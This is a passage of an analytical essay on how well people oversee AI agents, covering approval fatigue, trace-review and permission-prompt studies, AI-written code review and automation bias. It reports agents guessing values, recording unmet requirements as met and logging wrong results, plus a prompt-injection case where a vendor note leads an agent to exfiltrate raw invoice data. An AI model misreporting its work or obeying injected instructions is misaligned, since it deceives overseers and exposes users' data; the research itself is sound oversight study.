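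The post also doesn't give intervals for the decline or the number of testers at each stage. If 300 people saw the command late in their sessions, 5% would have a 95% interval of about 3% to 8%. If only 40 did, the interval would be about 1% to 17%, which includes the early rate. The post also doesn't report how often testers refused safe commands, so readers can't tell whether testers in long sessions had stopped reading or had become more reluctant to refuse anything.

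Anthropic published these results on 7 August 2026 to justify a product change. A week later, new sessions on several of its plans were due to start in "auto mode", which replaces most permission prompts with the automated check. The company therefore had a reason to choose a test that human reviewers would do badly on. The count of 143 may still be right, but an independent team should repeat the experiment with people working on their own code and the command appearing at randomly assigned times. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI tools, accepts that "confirmation fatigue is real". He asks for independent confirmation of a different claim in the post, about how well auto mode resists attacks hidden in the material an agent reads.

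Even if people in ordinary work caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still miss more than half. Owning the project could easily close part of the gap, but I would be surprised if it closed all of it.

### From approving to watching

People who stop approving every action might still supervise the agent in another way. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how Claude Code's users change with experience. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. People with around 10 sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns, while more experienced users did so in about 9%. (A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts.)

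Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving actions in advance to monitoring the work and stepping in when needed. That would be a reasonable use of limited attention, because a programmer who no longer has to approve every harmless command has more time to notice that the agent has misunderstood the task.

Part of the rise in interruptions may come from how the product works. Users who must approve each action can stop the agent by refusing, so they have little need to interrupt. Once they turn approval prompts off, interrupting is their main way to intervene. They could therefore step in less often overall even as they interrupt more. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more correction, and people who reach 750 sessions may have differed from other users from the start.

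People also interrupt for reasons largely unrelated to catching errors. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, which Claude itself sorted by reason, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help. The study doesn't report how many mistakes users missed. An interruption shows that someone was paying attention at that moment, but the 91% of turns without one may have been supervised well or not at all.

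The longer an agent works, the harder it is to monitor. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and most people can watch a screen for that long. But the longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, which is a long time to watch for a rare mistake. Data from Anthropic's other customers suggest that people are less involved when tasks are harder. People were involved in some way in 87% of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on highly complex ones. Both figures are probably too high because Claude tended to identify human involvement where there was none.

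Anthropic argues against rules requiring a person to approve every action, on the grounds that what matters is whether someone is in a position to intervene. The evidence on habituation supports this objection, but it doesn't show that watching the agent works better. According to the study, software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test and compare it before release, whereas a household user can't run a test to find out whether two storage accounts are duplicates.

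Once approval prompts are turned off, a supervisor's mistakes will mostly be omission errors, which explicit training did not reduce in Skitka's experiment. Warning people about automation bias may therefore help them less when they watch an agent than when they approve each action.

An interruption can also come too late. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions its other customers' agents took were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A user who notices a mistake in one of the other actions a few minutes later may still be able to fix it. But the cancellation that deletes the photographs could be irreversible, and a man who has turned off the prompts would have to interrupt the agent before that step.

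## How a plausible record of steps persuades the reviewer

A user who has turned off approval prompts can still read the trace while the agent works or after it finishes. Even if he reads all of it, he may conclude that the work is sound. Each step of the subscription job follows sensibly from the one before: the agent collects the charges, matches them, cancels the duplicates and asks for refunds. Someone doing the job by hand would probably take the same steps in the same order, and that order still looks sensible despite the mistake about the storage accounts.

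### Too long to read, too short to show the mistake

A full trace may contain the faulty step, but the reader has to find it. In one case, agents answering a trivia question about presidents' birthplaces produced a log of 7,230 words. Passi and Singh took this case from *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Epperson, Bansal and colleagues, 2025), which describes a tool for developers who work through such logs. The tool gives an overview of the agents' conversation and lets developers step through it one message at a time, but they still have to recognise the faulty message themselves.

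A summary is quicker to read than the full record of steps, but it can leave out the mistake. For example, a man with two storage accounts from the same company can't tell from "Found three pairs of duplicate subscriptions" that the agent identified duplicates by company name.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check such records, each with 12 employees of a large technology company who already knew about AI agents. The agent, Magentic-UI, operates a web browser. Its record shows the planned steps, each action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots.

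In the first study, participants had the agent do three tasks at once: put a Hawaiian pizza in an online basket, save all of a website's tuna appetiser recipes to a file, and work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Participants could edit the plan, take over the browser and try again, but 10 of the 12 completed attempts at the aquarium task still ended with a wrong answer, compared with 5 of 10 for the recipes and 1 of 9 for the pizza.

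The aquarium mistakes were easy to overlook. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth ticket price, so it estimated one. Only three of the participants in those attempts noticed, and none of them reached the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington state, which affected the price. Two people noticed, one because the agent prompted them and the other because they happened to be watching.

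These figures measure how well the person and the agent did together, so they don't show how many mistakes the reviewers missed. Some people noticed a mistake but couldn't fix it. One participant saw that the agent had found only five of six tuna recipes and decided that five was probably enough, which is a reasonable choice, not automation bias. The 10 wrong answers also come from a single task, and with only 12 attempts, the 95% interval for that task's error rate is about 52% to 98%.

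The one failed pizza order is a clearer case of misplaced trust. The participant had added two side dishes, and the log recorded three items in the basket. The participant believed the log, although the basket in the browser held only two items. This fits the definition of a commission error, because evidence against the log was available.

Many participants said they would want to leave the agent running and come back later. One said that with these tools "you sometimes disassociate yourself while it's like working" and then wonder what actually happened. Although this is only one person's comment, it suggests why a trace can be so persuasive. Someone who was thinking about something else has no memory of the run to compare with the trace, so they have to learn what happened from the agent's own record.

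### When the process looks reasonable

For their second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed three shorter ways to present a run. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. A citation design explained the answer in a short text, with links to screenshots. A specification listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made, such as that a museum member wouldn't bring guests. Participants imagined they had come back to a finished job and judged whether its answer was correct.

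| Design | Wrong answers recognised | Right answers recognised | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 390 seconds |
| Citations | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

Six of the 12 participants justified accepting a wrong answer by saying that the process seemed reasonable. One wrote that the steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct". Others pointed to supporting evidence, even though it didn't establish the answer.

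A sensible process may be only very weak evidence that an answer is right. Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of an agent's answers are right, and that the process looks sensible for 95% of the right answers and 85% of the wrong ones. Seeing a sensible process should then raise a reviewer's confidence from 50% to only about 53%, because 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.85) is 0.53. A flowchart can show the same good step, "Look up the youth ticket price", whether the agent found the price or guessed it.

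Reading the agent's steps does help when the agent has left one out. One participant correctly rejected an answer because the agent had never checked whether the person who wrote a review had a child. A missing step is easier to spot in a list than a step the agent carried out badly.

The difference between 39% and 65% is suggestive at best. It is the difference between 9 and 15 out of 23 judgements, and each design had its own tasks, so the flowchart's wrong answers may have been harder to recognise. People also spent about a third longer on the specification than on the flowchart, and they went back to the original trace eight times with the specification, four times with the flowchart and twice with the citations. The specification may have worked partly because it was confusing enough to make people look at the original trace.

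The biology laboratory's agent had the opposite problem. The lead researcher told Passi and Singh that its result was "numerically right but methodologically wrong". The agent had picked one fruit fly with plenty of labelled data and in effect copied that fly's figures for all the others. If three flies moved at 4, 10 and 16 millimetres per second, an agent that used only the middle fly would report the correct average of 10, but one that used only the slowest would report 4.

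A reviewer could have used a specification to catch this shortcut only if it required the agent to use every fly and the reviewer could confirm that the agent did. So a person has to know which parts of the method matter before they can write useful requirements.

### Faster and surer, but no better at finding errors

In their third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the specification and the full trace in one interface. Reviewers could click on a requirement or assumption to go straight to the highlighted text or screenshot behind it. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary trace. Half the answers in each set were wrong.

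The researchers reported the results as Hedges' *g*, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations:

g = J × (average with the new interface − average with the ordinary trace) ÷ standard deviation

J is a number slightly below 1 that corrects for the tendency of small samples to exaggerate an effect. Participants who had missed an error rated their confidence at 3.64 out of 7 on average with the ordinary trace and 4.82 with the new interface. Dividing the 1.18-point difference by the standard deviation of about 1.35 gives an uncorrected effect of about 0.88, and multiplying that by J gives roughly the reported *g* of 0.85. By convention, a *g* of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

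| Measure | Ordinary trace | New interface | *g* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time when people found the error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Confidence when people missed the error | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

With so few participants, the intervals are very wide. The new interface could have saved a lot of time or none, and its effect on accuracy could be large in one direction or moderate in the other. The interval for confidence barely excludes zero and probably understates the uncertainty, because it treats the missed errors as independent even though the same person could miss several.

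The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface. The small rise in correct judgements came from the right answers, because people rejected two of them with the ordinary trace and none with the new interface. So the new interface may have made people more willing to accept correct answers without helping them find errors.

The new interface also made confidence a poor guide to whether a review had succeeded. People who missed an error were more confident in their answer (4.82) than people who caught one (4.23). That gap could easily be due to chance, since it compares 11 judgements with 13. But an organisation could not have used these confidence ratings to tell which errors reviewers had missed.

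The interface's design may explain some of this. The researchers annotated each run by hand and followed the agent's own account, even where it was false. If the agent had wrongly recorded a requirement as met, reviewers saw a green tick beside it. The researchers suspect these ticks made people more confident.

Participants also tended to check what was easy to check. Ten of the 12 verified parts with a clear right answer, such as arithmetic, or checked whether a screenshot matched the text. Some then missed an error elsewhere. Correct arithmetic may reassure a reviewer about the whole answer, even if the agent started with the wrong ticket price.

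People also can't easily check what the agent never looked at. In most of the first study's failed recipe searches, the agent hadn't scrolled down to an appetiser section whose heading was already on the screen. The trace of such a search contains only the pages and recipes the agent did look at. One participant in the third study said they could check particular facts but had to trust that the search was complete.

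All of these participants may have reviewed more carefully than people do at home. They could use the web freely, and many did the task themselves, which could also have hidden a difference between the two interfaces. Several said they wouldn't go to that trouble in everyday life. But they had about five minutes per task and weren't checking work they had asked for, so people at home might still do better.

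### Taking part in the work

People might read more critically if they helped to make the plan or approved each step as the agent worked. He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) tested this in *Plan-Then-Execute* with 248 people recruited online. An agent based on GPT-3.5-turbo, a model now several generations old, planned and carried out six everyday tasks in a simulation, including a currency exchange and a trip to Japan. Some participants could edit the plan, some could approve or change each action, some could do both, and the rest only received the result.

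The researchers counted trust in a plan as "calibrated" if a person trusted a fully correct plan or distrusted a flawed one. Participants' trust was calibrated about half the time, whether or not they could edit the plan. Three of the agent's original plans were correct and three were flawed, so someone who trusted every plan would also have scored 50%. People who couldn't edit the plans came close to trusting every one. They trusted each correct plan at least 81% of the time and distrusted each flawed one at most 21% of the time.

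This measure somewhat overstates how gullible people were. For example, the plan for repaying a credit card counted as flawed, but the agent still completed that task correctly 78% of the time when it worked without any help, so trusting the plan was fairly reasonable.

The currency exchange is a better example of misplaced trust. The user wanted two transactions, and the agent's plan put both into one step. The agent could carry out only one action per step, so it always missed one unless someone changed the plan. At least 80% of the people who saw the unedited plan trusted it anyway. The tutorial had explained this limit, but someone who skimmed the plan would have seen both transactions and might have thought nothing was missing.

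Editing helped only a few people with that task, raising the success rate from zero to between 10% and 13%. But all three originally correct plans got worse on average when people could edit them. On a task about setting alarms, the success rate fell from 89–95% with the agent's own plan to 75–82% when people could edit it.

Approving each action made a clear difference only to the trip to Japan. The plan for that trip was correct, but the agent usually chose an itinerary that didn't match the request when carrying it out. When people had no say in the actions, 3% to 6% of the trips were correct, compared with 22% to 23% when they could approve or change each action. Even then, more than three-quarters of people ended up with the wrong trip.

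Across all six tasks, taking part in planning or execution did not consistently improve trust or results, and people who took part in both found the work more demanding. The incentives were weak, since the bonus was five pence for each good plan or correct result and nobody was going to take the trip. Claude Code's users, who reject 39% of the plans they see, have more reason to care what is in them. A newer agent would also make different mistakes. The study is therefore better evidence that involvement can fail to make people critical than that it usually fails to.

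### Permitted steps, forbidden result

Sometimes a person can read every approval prompt carefully and still approve something they have forbidden. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the external auditor only the summary totals. The agent then does the following:

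1. It reads a note from a vendor that contains hidden instructions.
2. It follows those instructions and copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv.
3. It asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor.

Nothing in the request is suspicious, because the user has allowed the agent to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient and the file has an ordinary name. The user can recognise the problem only by connecting the file to the rows that went into it and to the original instruction. Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation. A local violation is visible in the request itself, for example when the agent asks to send money to someone the user has ruled out.

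A person who approves the file after seeing only a bare prompt isn't necessarily showing automation bias, because the interface may have given them nothing else to check. How often people approve harmful requests therefore depends on both what the interface shows them and how carefully they read it.

Hossain and colleagues tested both with 80 unpaid volunteers, 20 for each of four interfaces. Every participant answered 12 requests, half of them harmful, for a total of 960 decisions. The simplest interface gave a short description of the action. The second added the action's exact details, such as the file and the recipient. The third also included the user's original instruction and a complete chronological log. The fourth contained the same facts as the log but linked the relevant events and described their combined effect. In the invoice example, it showed that the attachment was built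 from raw invoice rows and that sending it would transfer them to the auditor. The reviewer still had to decide whether that broke the rule.

| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, original instruction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
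| The same facts with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. They also approved slightly fewer harmless requests, but that drop was much smaller than the drop for harmful ones. The log evidently helped people tell the two apart, even though they had to work out for themselves which events mattered.

It is uncertain whether stating the consequence helped any further. People approved 29 of 120 harmful requests with the consequence stated and 39 of 120 with the log. After adjusting for differences between participants and scenarios, the researchers estimated that the statement reduced harmful approvals by 7.9 percentage points. If their statistical model is right, there is a 95% probability that the true difference lies between a reduction of 19.7 points and an increase of 3.8 (the 95% credible interval). They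 hadn't registered their analysis in advance and describe it as exploratory.

The statement didn't help reviewers catch violations that depended on connections across several steps. They approved 7 of 30 with each interface. Thirty decisions are too few to rule out a benefit, but these are the cases in which people most need help connecting the events. A single sentence may be too short to explain how information passed through several files before reaching the file the agent is about to send.

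Harmful requests would also be much rarer in ordinary use, and people tend to miss what they rarely see. If 1 request in 200 were harmful, a reviewer who spent 33 seconds on each request would read for nearly two hours, on average, to reach each harmful one. Even a reviewer who stayed as careful as the volunteers would approve about a quarter of the harmful requests.

### When explanations reduce overreliance

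Overreliance means accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong. An explanation can reduce overreliance by giving people something to check, or increase it by making the output more convincing. Hossain and colleagues say that explanations can increase overreliance unless they make the output easier to verify, and cite *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2023) in support.

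As noted earlier, a check has to be worth the effort. Suppose the household agent says that two charges are duplicates because they come from the same company. The man would have to search his emails for the two accounts to check this, and the explanation sounds good enough that he may not bother. If the agent instead showed the two account names side by side, he could see in seconds that they differ and that the charges are not duplicates.

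The interface that linked requirements to the trace seemed to help people find errors faster, but they didn't find more of them. Besides making checks quicker, an explanation has to direct people to evidence that would look different if the agent were wrong. For example, a screenshot of a price list with no youth ticket on it can expose a guessed price. A green tick based on the agent's own account would appear whether the agent had found the price or made it up.

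Asking the agent to explain itself more fully may not solve this. Passi and Singh warn that a model's account of its own reasoning can be incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect. The consequence statements in the approval study were meant to come from a separate record of the agent's actions and their effects, rather than from the agent's description of them. That may be why the statements seemed to help. But the studies differed in their tasks and participants, and the approval study showed reviewers only correct statements, so comparing the studies can't show whether this is the reason.

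A false consequence statement could be more dangerous than a long log, because it would give the reviewer a clear reason to approve. Hossain and colleagues say the next study should include deliberately wrong or incomplete statements to test whether reviewers open the underlying events and notice.

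## How closely people check automated work on the job

Most people in the experiments so far had little to lose if they missed a mistake. People at work could check much better than these volunteers did, because they have jobs to protect, colleagues who may find their errors, and far more knowledge of the task. But deadlines and other work to review could also make them check worse.

Human checking of automated work is easiest to study in software development, because companies keep records of who reviewed each change. A developer usually proposes a change as a pull request, which colleagues can comment on, approve or reject before someone merges it into the program. Agents now write many pull requests, and the people who review them are judging the result of many steps the agent took.

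### A company that doubled its output

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double their output of merged pull requests within a year. The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Among the 564 developers active for at least three months, average monthly output rose from 21.2 pull requests in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Other changes at the company contributed to the rise, and the researchers' more cautious estimate of the gain from AI is 1.46 times. By April 2026, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI.

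The share of pull requests that developers merged stayed roughly flat, and so did the share of reverts, which are changes that undo earlier ones. Reverts should have become more common if reviewers had begun to let through a lot of badly broken code, so their flat share is some evidence against a sudden collapse in quality.

Merge and revert rates are weak evidence of how well people reviewed the code. A merge rate can be high because reviewers approve everything or because careful reviewers receive good code. People revert a change only if they notice a problem and decide that undoing the change is the best fix. As He and colleagues acknowledge, these measures miss many defects, as well as code that will be hard to maintain.

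The review records changed a great deal:

| Share of pull requests | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed with a comment written by a person | about 39% | about 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Reviewed by an automated AI reviewer | about 19% | about 84% |

Reviewers commented on a smaller share of pull requests than before, but the totals don't suggest that they became lazier. The company had 3.1 times as many pull requests and only 1.5 times as many reviewers. Reviewers commented on 21% of the larger total, which is about 1.7 times as many pull requests as before. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment. The number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose about ninefold, from 11% of the old total to 32% of the new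 one.

That looks more like overload than complacency, though nobody measured the error rate, so it isn't clear how much checking the code needed. Part of the change also came from the company's decision to send some pull requests through automatic approval. An approval without comments may be a reflex, but it may also follow a careful reading that found nothing wrong.

Reviewers don't seem to have checked pull requests less carefully because AI wrote them. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, those labelled as AI-written drew about 9% more human comments after the announcement and took about 20% longer to go from first review to merge. They were also no less likely to receive a human review. Reviewers were apparently willing to check AI's work closely, but there was far more work than they could review.

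### Thinner reviews in public projects

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, examined public software projects from 224 organisations that develop AI or work on it. They counted how many comments human reviewers wrote per thousand lines of changed code. By June 2026, this rate had fallen to 36% of its early-2024 level for pull requests with signs of AI use, and to 46% for those without such signs.

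The two declines are so similar that AI authorship can't be the whole explanation, although some developers may have used AI without leaving any sign. The measure also falls when changes get longer. If a reviewer leaves two comments on a 50-line change and two on a 100-line change, the rate halves even if they read both just as carefully. The median increase in code submitted by regular contributors was 183%. Bodkin and colleagues, who use the decline to argue for a new kind of audit, call it suggestive of reduced attention, which seems about right.

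*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) reports that 61% of 33,596 pull requests written by agents received no review, but many projects rarely review anything. In projects that had pull requests from both agents and people, 29% of the agents' requests went unreviewed, compared with 35% of the people's. The published counts imply that at least one person reviewed about 30% of the agents' requests and 31% of the people's.

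About 26% of human comments on AI agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as an order to fix a failing test, compared with 2% of those on people's pull requests. A reviewer who gives such an order may have understood the problem, or may only have seen that a test failed. The remaining comments aren't all careful criticism either, because Duma and colleagues put "thanks" and "looks good to me" in the same category as detailed objections.

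Other studies have mixed findings on how closely people review AI-written code. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most pull requests people wrote with AI closed without an explicit review. Those from contributors with little ownership of the code passed faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members, the reverse of the usual pattern. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that projects merged agents' pull requests faster than people's, but requests from four of the five agents drew more comments. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, which found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code.

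Extra comments and review rounds could mean that reviewers paid closer attention or that the code was worse. To tell which, researchers need to know which pull requests contained mistakes, just as Anthropic knew which command was dangerous when it planted one among Claude Code's approval prompts. These review records don't include that information, so researchers can't use them to calculate what share of mistakes the reviewers caught.

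### What experienced developers check instead

Interviews can at least show what people look at. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers in mid-2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). All used coding agents at least weekly, and 12 worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers.

The developers rarely watched an agent while it ran. They did most of their checking before and after the run, and they relied on shortcuts when checking afterward. Several assumed that the agent's plan accurately reflected what it had done. One developer read the plan and raised any objections, but said, "I don't care what it does in between." Reading a plan takes much less time than reading the code, and the developers had often put real effort into writing it with the agent.

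Reviewing the plan alone works only if the agent carries it out properly. The agent that planned the trip to Japan usually didn't, so someone who reviewed only its plan would have approved the wrong trip.

Developers also took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. Tests can be a better check than reading the code, because they run it and may reveal errors that a tired reader would miss. But a test checks only what its author thought of. If an agent misunderstands the task and then writes both the code and the tests, the code can pass every test and still do the wrong thing. One developer argued that nobody would need to read the code if people took full responsibility for the tests, but those people would still have to make the difficult judgement of whether the tests check the right things.

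Developers also took shortcuts by skimming and by trusting the agent in areas they didn't know well. One had released a feature in Go, a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier. He said he reviewed every line and "they looked legit". Dhanorkar and colleagues see signs of automation bias in this kind of trust. His case is borderline because someone who barely knows a language may be unable to recognise evidence that the code is wrong, so his mistake, if he made one, was releasing code he couldn't judge.

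Not everyone took these shortcuts, and the same person might take them on one job but not another, which is sensible when the stakes differ. One developer working on a larger system read and approved every line because colleagues would rely on him to know exactly how the code worked. Another let agents "run wild" on prototypes that only had to work in a demonstration.

But careful review had become harder. Developers said they understood code less well when they hadn't written it, and one spent a long time working out how to change a font size. If they asked the agent to fix a mistake, it might change something else too, so they felt they had to review everything again, which gives a reviewer a reason to let a small flaw pass.

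These 17 people described their own habits, and their accounts don't include a count of the errors they missed. They mostly gave agents small tasks, which makes it more reasonable not to watch. The same habits may not work as well for someone who leaves an agent running for hours.

### Pathologists and a wrong estimate

Medicine has better measurements of error, but they mostly concern single recommendations. The two cases that follow involve no chain of actions.

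In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in an image. Each expert judged 20 images alone and then, at least two weeks later, judged the same images with an AI system's estimate on the screen. They had a ten-second countdown for half of the images in each round. The researchers counted an answer as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, a threshold that matters for some DNA tests.

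In 38 of the 560 judgements with AI, or about 7%, an expert who had been right without AI moved to the wrong side of the threshold after seeing a wrong AI estimate. In 29 others, a correct AI estimate moved an expert from wrong to right. On average, the experts' estimates were still closer to the truth with the AI's help. Without a countdown, their average error fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7.

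The 7% is calculated from all 560 judgements, including many in which the AI was right and couldn't have misled anyone. The rate was higher among cases where the expert was initially correct and the AI's estimate was wrong. However, people don't give identical answers two weeks apart, and no group repeated the task without AI, so some of the 38 reversals may have been ordinary inconsistency.

Time pressure did not make the reversals more common. There were 19 with the countdown and 19 without it. The resulting estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it, but with only 19 cases in each condition, chance could easily produce a gap that large. There is firmer evidence that the countdown made experts rely on the AI more in general. On a scale from 0 (ignoring its estimate) to 1 (adopting it completely), they averaged 0.54 with the countdown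 and 0.48 without it.

Moving about halfway towards an independent estimate is often a good way to use advice, so those averages don't by themselves show bias. More experienced pathologists moved less, as did those who had been more confident working alone. Those who felt more confident while using the AI moved more. Confidence can therefore be a good or a bad sign, depending on whether a person had it before the AI answered.

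Unlike most people who supervise agents, the pathologists had already judged each image themselves and had everything they needed to judge it again on the screen. The man with two storage accounts has neither advantage when his agent reports that it has cancelled three duplicates.

### Sign-off in 1.2 seconds

An employer can also arrange the work so that experts have no chance to use their judgement. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, published in 2023 by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, describes such a case. Cigna, an American health insurer, had a system that flagged claims when a test or procedure didn't match the diagnoses the company would pay for. Its doctors then signed off the refusals in batches. According to internal records, they refused more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

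At 1.2 seconds each, all 300,000 decisions took about 100 hours of doctors' time. Nobody can read a medical file that quickly, so the doctors can't have reviewed each patient's case before signing. The figure doesn't show how many refusals were wrong. Cigna disputed the report and said that the process sped up payment for routine, relatively cheap care.

The employer had set up a process in which opening the files was evidently not part of the doctors' job, so it would be misleading to call this only automation bias. A doctor who trusts a computer too much might look at the file and defer to the computer, or might personally decide not to open it. Training the doctors to be more sceptical would have done little unless they also had time to act on their doubts.

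### Who resists a wrong answer

Some studies of people who work with AI find no automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) reviews experiments on AI systems that explain their recommendations, and reports that nine found automation bias and four did not. The count is approximate because the list of nine includes one study twice.

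The studies may disagree largely because they used different kinds of participants. Five of the studies that found the bias used online crowd workers, who earned more by finishing quickly and had no stake in tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that found no bias used experts on tasks like those in their own work. A few studies did find the bias among experts on realistic tasks, but the evidence was much weaker.

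This is a good reason not to apply an error rate measured in crowd workers to a hospital. It doesn't show that expertise protects people, since the experts also had more realistic tasks and more reason to care. Many of the studies that found the bias asked people to predict an uncertain future, which is harder than checking a fact about the present. Counting studies also ignores their size, and a small experiment with busy professionals can easily miss a real effect.

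Parasuraman and Manzey found that complacency affects experts as well as novices. The findings are compatible if experts are good at judging a recommendation they have considered, but no better than anyone else at remembering to look while busy with something else. An expert who supervises an agent needs to remember to check its work and to judge it well.

Ziadeh and Knoche also point out that people rely on a recommendation more if they see it before forming their own view. People who use an agent nearly always see its answer first, because they use it to avoid working out the answer themselves.

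Students in the accountability experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick did better when they had to answer for their overall performance or accuracy. In the cockpit study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, telling professional pilots that they would have to account for their performance made no significant difference, but pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. Perhaps an experimenter's instructions can't do much to change how responsible professional pilots already feel.

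What people are accountable for affects how closely they check automated work. The software company in the study by He and colleagues measured its progress in merged pull requests. A reviewer who spent an afternoon finding a subtle bug would have protected the product but slowed the rate of merges, which management was watching.

People who distrust automated work don't necessarily check it more closely. In a survey of 239 practitioners, *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), most said they initially trusted pull requests written by AI less than those written by people. But they reported much the same range of checks for both, and much the same technical reasons for stopping a review. Skitka's students also underestimated their computer aid's reliability, yet still failed to check it.

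Distrust can also do harm. A pathologist who ignored the AI out of algorithm aversion would have avoided the 38 reversals but also missed the 29 corrections. Suspicion helps only if it leads the reviewer to a check that can distinguish good work from bad.

### The moral crumple zone

Accountability is fair, and likely to be useful, only if people can do something about the result. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, describes what happens when they can't. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure, which protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it. Bodkin and colleagues describe this person as accountable for a system they cannot understand or control.

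In 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself in Arizona struck and killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across the road. The safety driver had been looking at her phone. She later pleaded guilty to endangerment, while prosecutors brought no criminal charges against Uber. American crash investigators named the driver's distraction as the probable cause, but also criticised Uber for doing too little about the complacency that develops when people watch a system that usually works.

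The safety driver was partly responsible, because she could have watched the road. But Uber had given one person a monitoring task that people do badly, according to decades of research, and it had previously put two people in the car. If investigators looked only at her phone use, other companies would remain free to assign the task in the same way.

A user who clicks "Allow" may be in a similar position. The log records his consent to a cancellation, although the prompt never mentioned the photographs. If a company can cite that click whenever something goes wrong, it has less reason to improve the prompt. As the drone experiment suggested, a person with only one real option may not feel responsible for an action the log attributes to him.

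*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), by the legal and policy scholar Ben Green, examines 41 policies that call for people to oversee algorithms used by governments. Green finds that the evidence suggests people can't do what most of these policies expect of them. He argues that requiring human review can therefore do harm, because it makes a faulty or controversial system seem acceptable. An agency can buy a system that it couldn't otherwise defend, promise that an official will make the final decision, and blame the official if the system fails.

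Green wants governments to shift the burden of proof to agencies that want to use algorithms. An agency would have to show that an algorithm is suitable for the decision at all and provide evidence that the human oversight it proposes works. The public would then have a say before the agency adopted the algorithm.

Imperfect review still catches some mistakes, however. Even Skitka's students refused about a third of the wrong directions, and in tests by Tang and colleagues, human oversight helped agents avoid some manipulative designs. Removing the reviewer from a system that will run anyway could therefore make things worse. Green's argument is strongest earlier, when an agency is deciding whether to use the system. If the case for using it depends on a reviewer catching errors, someone should measure how many the reviewer catches.

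### What the EU AI Act asks of a supervisor

The European Union's AI Act mentions automation bias by name. Article 14 covers high-risk AI systems, such as those employers use to select job applicants. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand what the systems can and can't do, notice anomalies, interpret the output correctly, and override or stop the systems. The design must also enable overseers to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on the systems' output.

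These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed fields such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Whether a system counts as high-risk depends mainly on its use, so the Act would not normally require them for an agent that cancels household subscriptions.

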